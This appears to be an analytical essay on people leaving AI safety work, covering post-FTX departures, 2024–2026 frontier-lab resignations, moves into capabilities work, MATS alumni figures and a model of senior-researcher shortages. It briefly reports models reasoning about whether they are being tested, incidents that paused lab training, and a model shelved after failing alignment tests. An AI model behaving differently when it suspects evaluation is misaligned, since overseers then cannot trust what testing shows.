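Some people think scandals drove out those with the best judgment. Rationalists call this evaporative cooling. The people most troubled by a group's conduct leave first, so the remaining members are less critical on average and the next person with doubts has fewer allies. Habryka once gave this as a reason not to resign from positions where he might improve things. The survey results partly fit the idea, since the most engaged members were especially worried about the leadership and the longest-serving members are now the least satisfied.

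The claim about judgment is hard to test without assuming the answer. Someone who left after FTX might have acted out of integrity, but could also have been impatient or had a good job offer. Some people who saw the problems clearly stayed to fix them. Long-standing members may also be dissatisfied because EA moved away from global poverty, which was its main concern when they joined.

The other view is that most people dropped the EA label without leaving. The 31% who stopped saying "EA" while promoting the same ideas support this, as do the three farewells. In 2025 a commenter on *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* wanted a few high-status people to say publicly that they still identified with EA, which suggests that keeping quiet about it had become common. This view explains the available evidence better, at least for AI safety, but that evidence comes mostly from people who could still be reached,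 and they are the most likely to have changed only the label.

A critic who stops attending EA events but keeps a safety job still contributes to the field as a researcher, but the community has lost someone who might have objected to its next bad decision. If the community's leaders still influence hiring and grants, that loss could harm the field even if no researchers leave.

A cohort study of everyone who had an AI safety job or grant in October 2022 could test this by comparing people who belonged to the EA or rationalist communities before FTX collapsed with people who did not. Researchers would have to analyze people with FTX grants separately. If 5% of each group had been leaving each year, and that rose to 13% among community members but not among the others, scandal would be a likely cause. With 200 people in each group, the study would probably detect a difference that large. It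 would not detect a rise from 5% to 7%, and the field in 2022 was too small to provide a much bigger sample.

Some of the records already exist. Rethink Priorities has email addresses for survey respondents who agreed to further contact, and could ask those who worked on AI in 2022 where they work now. The LinkedIn profiles used in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* could provide employment histories for some former fellows, but they rarely show whether someone has stopped going to EA events.

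Testing whether the people who left had better judgment would require more evidence, such as forecasts made before November 2022 or written warnings about FTX and other organizations. Reviewers could score these without knowing who had left. If those who left scored about the same as those who stayed, the evaporative cooling theory would look much weaker.

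## Quitting a frontier lab and moving into capabilities work

When someone resigns from a frontier lab over safety, it may only be turnover, though news reports often treat it as a loss to AI safety. Many of these people continue similar work for another employer, and some never did safety work at the lab. Moving from a safety job to a capabilities job is attrition, but it seldom makes the news and is hard to count.

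### OpenAI's losses in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI under its current leaders, but his statement is weak evidence because OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it.

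By then, according to one list, seven safety-minded people had quit or lost their jobs since the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that he thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AI that could match people at most mental work, and was not ready for the consequences. This was his main worry, and he suspected the others shared it. He also said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks.

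OpenAI lost much of its safety leadership that year, but the field lost far less because several of the people who left stayed in it. Leike became co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and Miles Brundage, whose AGI Readiness team OpenAI also disbanded, planned to work on policy independently of the industry, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of the seven, started an investment fund, which looks more like attrition.

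### Closing a safety team

In February 2026 OpenAI ended its Mission Alignment team, 16 months after forming it. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and took the title of chief futurist. Intelligibberish, a critical blog, wrote in *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) that OpenAI moved the team's work into other groups. The team's closure therefore doesn't show how many people left the company, let alone the field.

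Later that year OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems for two years, left after the change. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* notes that this was the second such merger in less than two years. Safety staff may find it harder to delay a launch if their boss is also responsible for building the model, but they may also have less trouble getting their methods used, which Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind considers the bigger challenge.

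### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February, warning that the world was in peril. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) reports that he could not reconcile his work with his values and said he hoped to study poetry, which would mean leaving AI safety work. Sharma led one of Anthropic's safety teams, which researched safeguards, though the article's headline calls him the company's head of AI safety.

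Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI since 2024, announced her resignation the same month in a New York Times essay. She objected to the company's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, which she thought would conflict with users' interests. OpenAI had said that it would label the ads and that they would not affect ChatGPT's answers. Her complaint was about a product that could manipulate people, and it isn't clear that her job fell within AI safety as defined here.

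Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, in which he accuses Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic had grasped them but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down.

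Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which gives a model most of its abilities. That is capabilities work, so his departure was not attrition from AI safety work. He decided to leave the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but expected that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

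Two Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of Coxon's statement. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, wrote that people there really do believe AI could kill everyone, and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, said that more senior employees were more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both. They agreed with Coxon about much of the danger and still worked at Anthropic, so fear of the technology doesn't by itself explain who quits.

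David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn after three and a half years, having led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson thought this method guaranteed periodic failures, which were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, but nobody has reported a connection to Robinson's departure.

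Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement became news, but stayed in AI safety by joining METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that governments are unlikely to restrain AI development while people outside the companies cannot see what is happening inside. An independent evaluator could help give them that information.

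| Person | Work at the lab | What came next | Effect on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Led alignment research at OpenAI | Alignment research at Anthropic | Moved safety work |
| Brundage | Led AGI Readiness at OpenAI | Planned independent policy work | Moved safety work |
| Benton | Safety research at Anthropic | METR | Moved safety work |
| Sharma | Safeguards research at Anthropic | Hoped to study poetry | Left safety work |
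| Robinson | Safety reports at OpenAI | Unknown | Lost to OpenAI, perhaps not to the field |
| Hitzig | Research at OpenAI | Unknown | Unclear |
| Coxon | Pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic | Decided to leave the industry | No loss, because he did capabilities work |

Only Sharma is a fairly clear case of attrition, but public resignations overrepresent departures on principle. Robinson could still join a safety nonprofit.

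Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, is another borderline case. On 1 December, about three months after leaving, he published a 4,000-word letter to his former colleagues. According to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), he argued that Anthropic's belief that only it would take the right precautions had sped up the AI race. Research infrastructure can serve both safety and capabilities teams, so his job title doesn't show what AI safety lost when he left.

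### Should safety staff leave the labs?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to quit frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that the companies' safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

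Bengio also says he spent years mistakenly telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time, because he wanted to continue the research he loved. He thinks people at the labs should ask whether they are doing the same. He would also like some of them to work for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero needs researchers, so he isn't a neutral adviser, but it does give people who accept his argument another place to work.

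He concedes that lab employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. They may also have more influence. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter calling for ways to slow AI development deliberately, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nolan reports that the two companies later paused some training while they investigated incidents involving their models, partly because of concerns like those in the letter. But the influence had limits, since OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

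Some staff fear that less careful people would replace them. If a lab could easily hire someone just as good, one resignation would neither harm its safety work much nor do much to slow the lab down. A resignation would slow the lab more if good replacements are rare, but it would also make the lab's models less safe in the short run. Bengio's argument is stronger if many people leave together and explain why, since a company can ignore one resignation more easily than the loss of a whole department.

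Whether a safety researcher should stay at a frontier lab probably depends on the job. Someone whose tests can stop a release has a good reason to stay. For example, Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model fell short in alignment tests. A researcher whose findings never change a decision has less reason to stay, especially if METR or LawZero could use the same skills.

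If a tenth of the labs' safety staff followed Bengio's advice and all of them joined safety nonprofits, the field would lose nobody.

### How many MATS alumni do capabilities work

The best available figures on moves into capabilities work come from MATS's 2024 alumni survey. One respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, while 35 had jobs or internships in alignment or control.

A later online comment reports about eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. The commenter refers to "our alumni", so is presumably someone at MATS, and mentions long-term career data but doesn't give the number of people, the dates or the definitions. The claim deserves some weight as an insider's summary, but less than a published count would.

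The two figures are more consistent than they look. At eight to one, about 11% of alumni working in safety or capabilities would be in capabilities. One person out of 36 is 2.8%, but in such a small sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 15%, which includes 11%. In a correction to the survey report, MATS lists three alumni who chose the capabilities category, two of whom answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. Adding those two would change the ratio from 35 to 1 to about 12 to 1, though adding any late answers from people in safety jobs would raise it again.

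Missing answers could explain the rest. About 85 alumni didn't respond, and those who had joined capabilities teams may have been reluctant to tell a safety program. If half of the 85 had safety jobs and nine worked on capabilities, the overall ratio of safety to capabilities jobs would be about eight to one. Alumni in later data would also have had more time to change jobs, and some would have finished the program when labs were hiring more.

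Neither figure measures attrition directly, because some of these alumni may never have had a safety job to leave.

### Alignment and pretraining at once

Of the three alumni in the capabilities category, one described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. The second job looks like capabilities work, but the third could well be safety work, even though the person doing it chose the capabilities category.

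A job that mixes safety and capabilities work is harder to classify. Pretraining includes choosing the text that a model learns from, and that choice could affect how the model behaves. If Adrià Garriga-Alonso is right that models absorb human values from this text, some alignment work has to happen during pretraining. A researcher might remove instructions for making weapons from the training data, or test whether certain documents make a model more deceptive. But the same researcher could spend one day a week on this work and the other four making the model better at writing code.

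One test of whether a job is safety or capabilities work is whether a lab that cared only about its model's abilities would still pay for it. Such a lab would pay for faster training, but probably not for research on deception that users never notice. For jobs that mix the two, a survey could ask how people divide their time and count a job as half safety and half capabilities where appropriate.

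### Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, before launching a company called Mechanize in April 2025. They planned to build simulated workplaces and other material for training AI agents to do more jobs, which is capabilities work, with the eventual aim of automating all work.

Some people in AI safety were angry because Epoch had received money from funders worried about AI risk. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone wrote that the launch seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been feeding into capabilities work. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute respected the founders' earlier research but expected the automation of most work to be a huge loss for most people, whereas the founders thought it would make people much richer.

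Epoch publishes forecasts and data that AI companies, governments and safety researchers can use, so its staff had not necessarily been doing safety work. Before Mechanize, Barnett had argued publicly that an AI takeover was less likely than many people in the field believed. He seems to have acted on views he already held, and a funder who had asked about them might have been less surprised.

### Why people make the move

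Pay is an obvious explanation. In September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so even a small shareholding could be worth a lot to an employee. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he still had shares in OpenAI. Others may wait for their shares to vest before resigning.

Money explains a move from a nonprofit to a lab better than a move between two teams at the same lab, where safety and capabilities researchers probably have similar salaries and equity. Money may also matter less to people at the start of their careers. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. But working unpaid for a few months is much easier than accepting a low salary for ten years, and people may overstate their willingness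 to go unpaid.

Computing power also attracts researchers to capabilities work, because some experiments need the largest models. A safety job at a lab can provide access to those models too, but not always enough. Leike said that his OpenAI team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A researcher in that position could join a capabilities team to get experiments done, or move to another lab, as Leike did.

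One MATS alumnus who was about to join Hubinger's team wanted to contribute to alignment, gain engineering experience at a frontier lab and build up savings. Someone could join a pretraining team for the last two reasons. People who move to capabilities work for experience may intend to return to safety work later, but a survey that records only their current job can't show whether they return.

Beliefs can also change, as when someone decides that alignment is nearly solved. Working close to the technology may contribute to this. People whose friends build AI will probably hear more arguments for building it, and Bengio's account suggests that enjoying the research makes such arguments easier to accept. But Coxon worked on pretraining for three years and became worried enough to quit. He said that models thinking about whether they were being tested was a daily fact of his job.

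Some people think capabilities work helps safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that making future AI safe will require more powerful AI, though he also favors slowing down. Others argue that a careful company must stay ahead of less careful ones. Zarkesh objects that this gives the careful company a reason to race, and several companies can each believe they are the careful one.

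People who join a lab don't necessarily join its capabilities staff. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith describes leaving the funder after nearly seven years, much of it spent on research into AI risk, to help design the character and written principles of Anthropic's model, Claude. The job's main purpose is safety, though a better-behaved model is also easier to sell.

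### Does safety training mostly help capabilities teams?

Critics of fellowships argue that they train people whom AI companies then hire to build more powerful models. Taken literally, the claim that this is the main result doesn't fit the MATS figures, which show eight alumni working in safety for every one in capabilities. In a group of 90 alumni in either kind of job, 80 would work in safety and ten in capabilities. Some alumni are missing from the data, but more than 45 of the 90 would have to work in capabilities to form a majority.

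The training must also have made a difference, since MATS seems to help people get jobs. Among alumni who got past a first interview and answered the question, only 8% said the program had not contributed to their progress. One respondent would probably not have gone into technical research without it, and wasn't sure whether the change was good for the world. Another, already a machine-learning engineer, thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in that job. A capabilities team could have hired the second person without MATS, so the program would not deserve all the blame if one hired them later.

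Even if a fellowship adds people to capabilities teams, it may do more good than harm because safety has so few researchers. One commenter imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, with a program sending 500 people to each group. Capabilities would grow by 5% and safety by 50%, leaving seven capabilities researchers for every safety researcher instead of ten. But if the extra 500 capabilities researchers brought dangerous systems closer by several months, the larger safety field would have less time to prepare.

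The commenter who gave the eight-to-one figure thought training would do as much good as harm if it produced one safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, or perhaps for every ten. On those guesses, MATS's ratio is 80 to 800 times better than it needs to be. Someone who works for the program has an incentive to think so. Still, with eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, the program would do net harm only if the average capabilities hire did more than eight times as much harm as the average safety hire did good.

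The critics have a better case if safety jobs themselves speed up AI. Another commenter argued that much alignment research makes current models reliable enough to release without solving the harder problem of controlling systems far smarter than people. If that were true of the work done by half of the 80 alumni in safety jobs, 50 of the 90 would mainly be helping capabilities, and the critics would be right. Nobody has measured that share, and measuring it would be hard because the same research can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

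This objection is to some safety research, regardless of who trained the researchers. A fellowship that agreed with it could still train people for independent evaluation, policy or research that companies have little commercial reason to fund. MATS could make the dispute easier to judge by publishing how many alumni work on each kind of project, with separate figures for safety and training teams at the same lab.

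## How exits affect the shortage of senior researchers

A fellowship can prepare someone for a first job in AI safety in a few months, but it takes years to become a senior researcher who can set a research agenda, work without supervision and mentor others. Many employers say they can't find enough senior researchers. If they're right, losing one harms the field more than a count of departures would show. But the field could have a shortage even if no senior researchers ever left.

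### What employers say they lack

In the MATS interviews of late 2025, John Teichman heard from 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders that there were plenty of talented juniors but too few people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality drops, so technical organizations look for recruits who can contribute from the start with little supervision. They turn away promising juniors they would have to train.

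The shortage also makes employers afraid of hiring the wrong person. They rely more on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they trust, than on credentials, interviews or even publications. Organizations have found that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

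These are impressions from organizations that MATS chose using its own knowledge of the field. Few of the interviews were about governance, and Teichman rarely gives the number of people who made a point. Some large organizations also had a different problem, which was that internal headcount limits stopped them from taking on more people even though they had the capacity.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that managers most wanted people who could own and lead work, and that they accepted experience from other fields because so few people have spent five years in AI safety.

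80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders in 2025 and got different answers. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists the hardest people to find as chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. Senior researchers aren't on the list. But Barnes was writing a short newsletter to encourage job hunters, and may have left out less encouraging answers.

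*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of published evidence and concludes that the field is short of senior researchers, especially research managers. It cautions that most of the evidence outside grantmaking comes from MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd. Several reports of a shortage may therefore trace back to one organization.

### Are there too few mentors?

MATS's summer 2026 program, its largest at the time, had 100 mentors and places for 120 fellows. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied. Mentors and their research groups ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The waitlisted applicants are better evidence of wasted talent than the roughly 2,000 who were rejected, because a possible supervisor had looked at their work and thought it good enough to rank.

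However, MATS turns away most people who offer to mentor. In a discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd reported that MATS had accepted 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, down from 100% in summer 2022. Mentor applications were growing by 50% a year, twice as fast as the number of working researchers. MATS may have judged many of these applicants too inexperienced, or it may have lacked the money and staff to support more. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for. This evidence suggests that people who meet a high standard are scarcer than people willing to mentor.

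One critic of Kidd's post thought MATS had dropped nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems in alignment and replaced them with people working on easier ones. Kidd told another critic that MATS had moved towards experimental research and that mentors' ratings of fellows had risen. If the first critic is right, the scarcest senior researchers are those who can start a new line of research, and adding mentors in popular subjects would not replace them.

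### What the field loses when a senior leaves

Suppose the mentor who met Marta every two weeks takes a job at a weather-forecasting company. The field immediately loses the mentor's research. The people who would have trained with the mentor next year have to find someone else. The mentor can still recommend Marta, but the recommendation will carry less weight as the mentor loses touch with the field and the people who hire in it.

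When a mentor leaves, the field also gradually loses future trainees who would have become senior researchers. If the mentor would have trained three people a year, and one in ten would have become senior, the field loses one future senior researcher roughly every three years. Senior researchers are hard to replace quickly. Kidd has described developing a researcher as slow, with a high drop-out rate, and often requiring an apprenticeship to pass on knowledge nobody has written down.

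When a mentor leaves, the damage depends on who can replace them. MATS could probably choose a replacement from the mentor applicants it had rejected, though one it had rated lower. A five-person nonprofit built around the mentor's ideas might have nobody who could take over.

If a senior researcher left a large team, their supervision work would have to be spread among people who are already busy. In January 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said some people at OpenAI managed 10 to 20 others and one person on Anthropic's alignment science team managed 18. If five managers had 15 people each and one manager left, the other four would have almost 19 each. Kidd thought management was already the main limit on hiring at fast-growing organizations. These organizations ask whether a recruit is worth the extra supervision and could soon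 supervise others.

### A model of growth

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these losses add up. Each senior researcher trains three people a year, 10% of whom become senior four years later. Senior researchers leave at a rate *d*, and their number grows at a constant rate *g*.

The people becoming senior this year trained under the seniors of four years ago. If the group has been growing at rate *g*, there were only e^(−4*g*) times as many seniors then as now. New seniors each year therefore equal 3 × 0.10 × e^(−4*g*) of today's total. Growth is new seniors minus exits, so

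*g* + *d* = 0.3e^(−4*g*).

If 5% of senior researchers leave each year, their number grows by about 13% a year and doubles in a little over five years. If 15% leave, growth falls to about 7% and doubling takes more than nine years. Starting from 100 senior researchers, the field would have about 360 after ten years at the lower exit rate and 210 at the higher.

Growth falls by six points rather than ten because a slower-growing group had more seniors four years ago relative to its current size, and so has proportionally more trainees maturing now. This adjustment takes time, so if exits jumped from 5% to 15%, growth would at first drop to about 3%, and after four years there would be about 127 seniors instead of 168.

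| Change to the starting assumptions | Yearly growth in seniors |
|---|---|
| None (5% leave each year) | 13% |
| 15% leave each year | 7% |
| 5% of trainees become senior, not 10% | 7% |
| Each senior trains 1.2 people a year, not three | 5% |
| Trainees need six years to become senior, not four | 11% |

Nobody has measured these inputs across the field. The figures for staff of effective altruist organizations are consistent with an annual loss of 2% to 10%. If senior researchers left at those rates, the model would give growth of 15% at the lowest exit rate and 10% at the highest. The share of trainees who become senior is much less certain, and could as easily be 3% as 20%. That range gives growth of 3% to 21%, so the share matters more than the exit rate.

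*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have founded an AI safety organization. This is a rough indication of how many alumni can mentor researchers, since some founders couldn't and many good mentors never start an organization. MATS could get a better estimate by counting how many alumni of its first few programs now supervise other people.

The number of people each senior trains is also uncertain. A MATS mentor who takes part once a year trains an average of 1.2 people a year, based on 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If seniors did no other training, an annual exit rate of 15% would shrink their number by about 2% a year, because the average senior would stay for just under seven years and train only 0.8 successors. High attrition is therefore most dangerous in parts of the field where seniors do little training.

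### Newcomers, labs and management

The shortage has at least three possible explanations besides attrition. One is that juniors are arriving faster than anyone can train them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the source of the estimate of 1,100 workers, puts growth in technical staff at 21% a year. It assumes that each organization has always been its present size, so the rate mainly reflects how quickly people start new organizations. Kidd puts growth in the number of working researchers at 25% a year.

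Suppose there are 300 juniors and 100 seniors, and the number of juniors grows by 25% a year whether or not anyone can supervise them. After four years there are 732 juniors.

| Seniors who leave each year | Seniors after four years | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 189 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 168 | 4.4 |
| 15% | 134 | 5.5 |

The shortage worsens even if no seniors leave, because there were only three juniors per senior at the start. Attrition of 5% makes it slightly worse, and attrition of 15% makes it much worse. On these figures, rapid recruitment explains the shortage better than exits do, unless seniors leave much more often than the staff of effective altruist organizations did.

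Another possibility is that the field has enough senior researchers but too many of them work at frontier labs. The 2025 growth analysis counted 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, or 14% of the technical field. Readers thought this count was too low, and its writer agreed that it might be. Mentat reports that Olson counted about 373 at four labs. Using that figure instead would raise the labs' share to about 42%. The two counts have different dates and definitions, and neither separates out senior researchers.

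When a senior researcher leaves a nonprofit to do safety work at a lab, the nonprofit loses them but the field does not. If 60 of the field's 100 senior researchers worked outside the labs and ten of those 60 moved to a lab, outside organizations would lose a sixth of their senior researchers, but attrition from the field would be zero.

Senior researchers at labs can still train outsiders. For example, Anthropic's alignment science team took MATS fellows in summer 2026. But the training can also draw people into the labs. More than 40% of the first group in Anthropic's own fellowship went on to work there full-time. The organizations BlueDot spoke to, which had fewer than 50 staff, couldn't match the pay of large technology companies.

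Some of these moves may still help safety overall, because only people inside a lab can do certain work, such as making a released model safer without making it worse at other tasks.

Senior researchers also stop doing research when they become managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that when an organization can't find a leader, a researcher may take the role out of duty, and outsiders never see the vacancy. Such moves could explain a shortage of people who set research agendas, but they may ease the shortage of mentors, unless the researcher leads the team badly.

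Grantmaking takes people away from research and mentoring, but too few people do it to explain much of the shortage. The same review cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, some of whom took the job soon after graduate school. Even if a quarter of them had been senior researchers, that would be at most 15 people. One grantmaker told the review's writer that moving an effective senior person into grantmaking often loses more than it gains, which is partly why funders hire young people.

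Attrition probably makes the shortage worse without being its main cause. To test this, funders could ask every organization they support how many of its staff can set a research agenda and supervise others, how many such people left in the past year, and whether they went to a lab, another nonprofit, a management job or a different field.

### Experienced people from other fields

The field can also recruit people who already have 10 or 20 years of experience. In the model, each recruit who becomes a senior researcher soon after arriving makes up for one exit. Ten such recruits a year for every 100 senior researchers would cancel out a rise in the annual exit rate from 5% to 15%.

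Yvette Bourcicot, a senior fellow listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026), spent more than two decades in national security and technology policy and helped write the US Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons. A recent graduate could not get that knowledge of how government works from a short course. Teichman's interviewees saw this kind of experience as the main gap among candidates for governance jobs.

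Experience doesn't transfer equally well to every job. An engineering manager may know how to give feedback and run a project, but not which alignment problems are worth a year of someone's time. Kidd says it is very hard to find people who are both excellent managers and experienced researchers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organizations hiring senior operations staff face a similar problem, because they mostly have to choose between juniors who care about AI risk and experienced people who don't.

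In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, several participants suggested that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most non-technical jobs within weeks. A commenter doubted this unless the person got a lot of individual mentoring, which few people seem to provide. If the commenter is right, experienced recruits would need some help from already overloaded seniors, though probably for months rather than years.

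Older candidates also have more to give up. The median MATS fellow is 27. The autumn program ran for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London (MATS, 2026), which is easier for a single graduate to attend than for a parent who lives elsewhere. A 45-year-old lawyer might have to accept lower pay and a less senior title, and ask a spouse to change jobs. The lawyer could also go back to a law firm if the work was disappointing.

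Experienced recruits may therefore leave sooner, though nobody has published figures. Even a short stay could be worthwhile. Someone who spends a year learning the subject and leaves after three years has done two years of senior work. In the model, a junior trainee has a 10% chance of becoming senior, so if those who succeed stay for another ten years, the average trainee provides one year of senior work.

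### How automation changes the need for seniors

Some teams at frontier labs told Teichman that AI had completely changed how they worked within three years. Senior engineers got more out of the tools because they noticed when AI-written code was badly designed and told the system how to fix it. Juniors more often accepted such code, which someone later had to rewrite.

Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and to put more value on choosing good research questions, making strategic judgments and directing AI systems. These forecasts could be wrong, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 report on hiring needs held up. But AI coding agents have improved a lot since the interviews, so the change could come sooner than employers thought.

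Kidd sees one advantage for younger people, who often have more practice with the latest tools. He also advises researchers to learn to manage people, because he expects demand for managers to overtake demand for people who run experiments.

Automation could make the shortage of seniors worse later. If AI does tasks that juniors used to do, each organization has less reason to hire and train them. In the model, halving the number of trainees would cut growth in seniors from 13% to 7%, the same drop that tripling the exit rate would cause. No single employer would see the harm, because each would save its seniors' time now and none would record the missing seniors as a loss four years later.

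AI might also help juniors learn faster. If they could run in two years the experiments that used to take four, and their judgment improved at the same faster pace, the number of seniors would grow by about 17% a year. But people may learn judgment partly by writing bad code and repairing it, and running more experiments may not replace that.

### Keeping a senior or training juniors

The case for training juniors depends on how much time they have to become seniors. Suppose a funder must choose between persuading one senior to stay and training ten juniors, one of whom will become senior after four years. The table shows how many years of senior work each option would provide before AI can do the job better, assuming nobody leaves.

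| Years until AI can do the work | From keeping the senior | From training ten juniors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |

Short timelines are therefore a strong reason to keep senior researchers. In January 2026, Kidd was planning around a central estimate of 2033 for human-level AI, with a 20% chance that it would arrive by 2028. Prominent forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

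The table leaves out what juniors contribute before they become senior. More than 80% of the first group of Anthropic fellows produced papers, so training people can yield research within a year. The table also leaves out the senior's mentoring, which would strengthen the case for keeping the senior if the trainees had enough time to benefit.

Some research doesn't go faster when more people work on it, as Garrett Baker pointed out to Kidd in a discussion on *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. If each step of a project depends on the last, a senior researcher who already understands the problem may be worth more than a large group of newcomers. Other work, such as testing a model in many different situations, is easier to divide among junior researchers.

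Managers who expect short timelines may also be tempted to work their senior researchers to exhaustion. Suppose a senior researcher working at a punishing pace would produce 20% more a year but quit after two years. The field would get 2.4 years' worth of work instead of two if only two years remain, but 2.4 instead of ten if ten years remain. Even a 5% chance of having the full ten years is enough to make the steady pace equally good on average, assuming the exhausted researcher lasts the two years without making serious mistakes.
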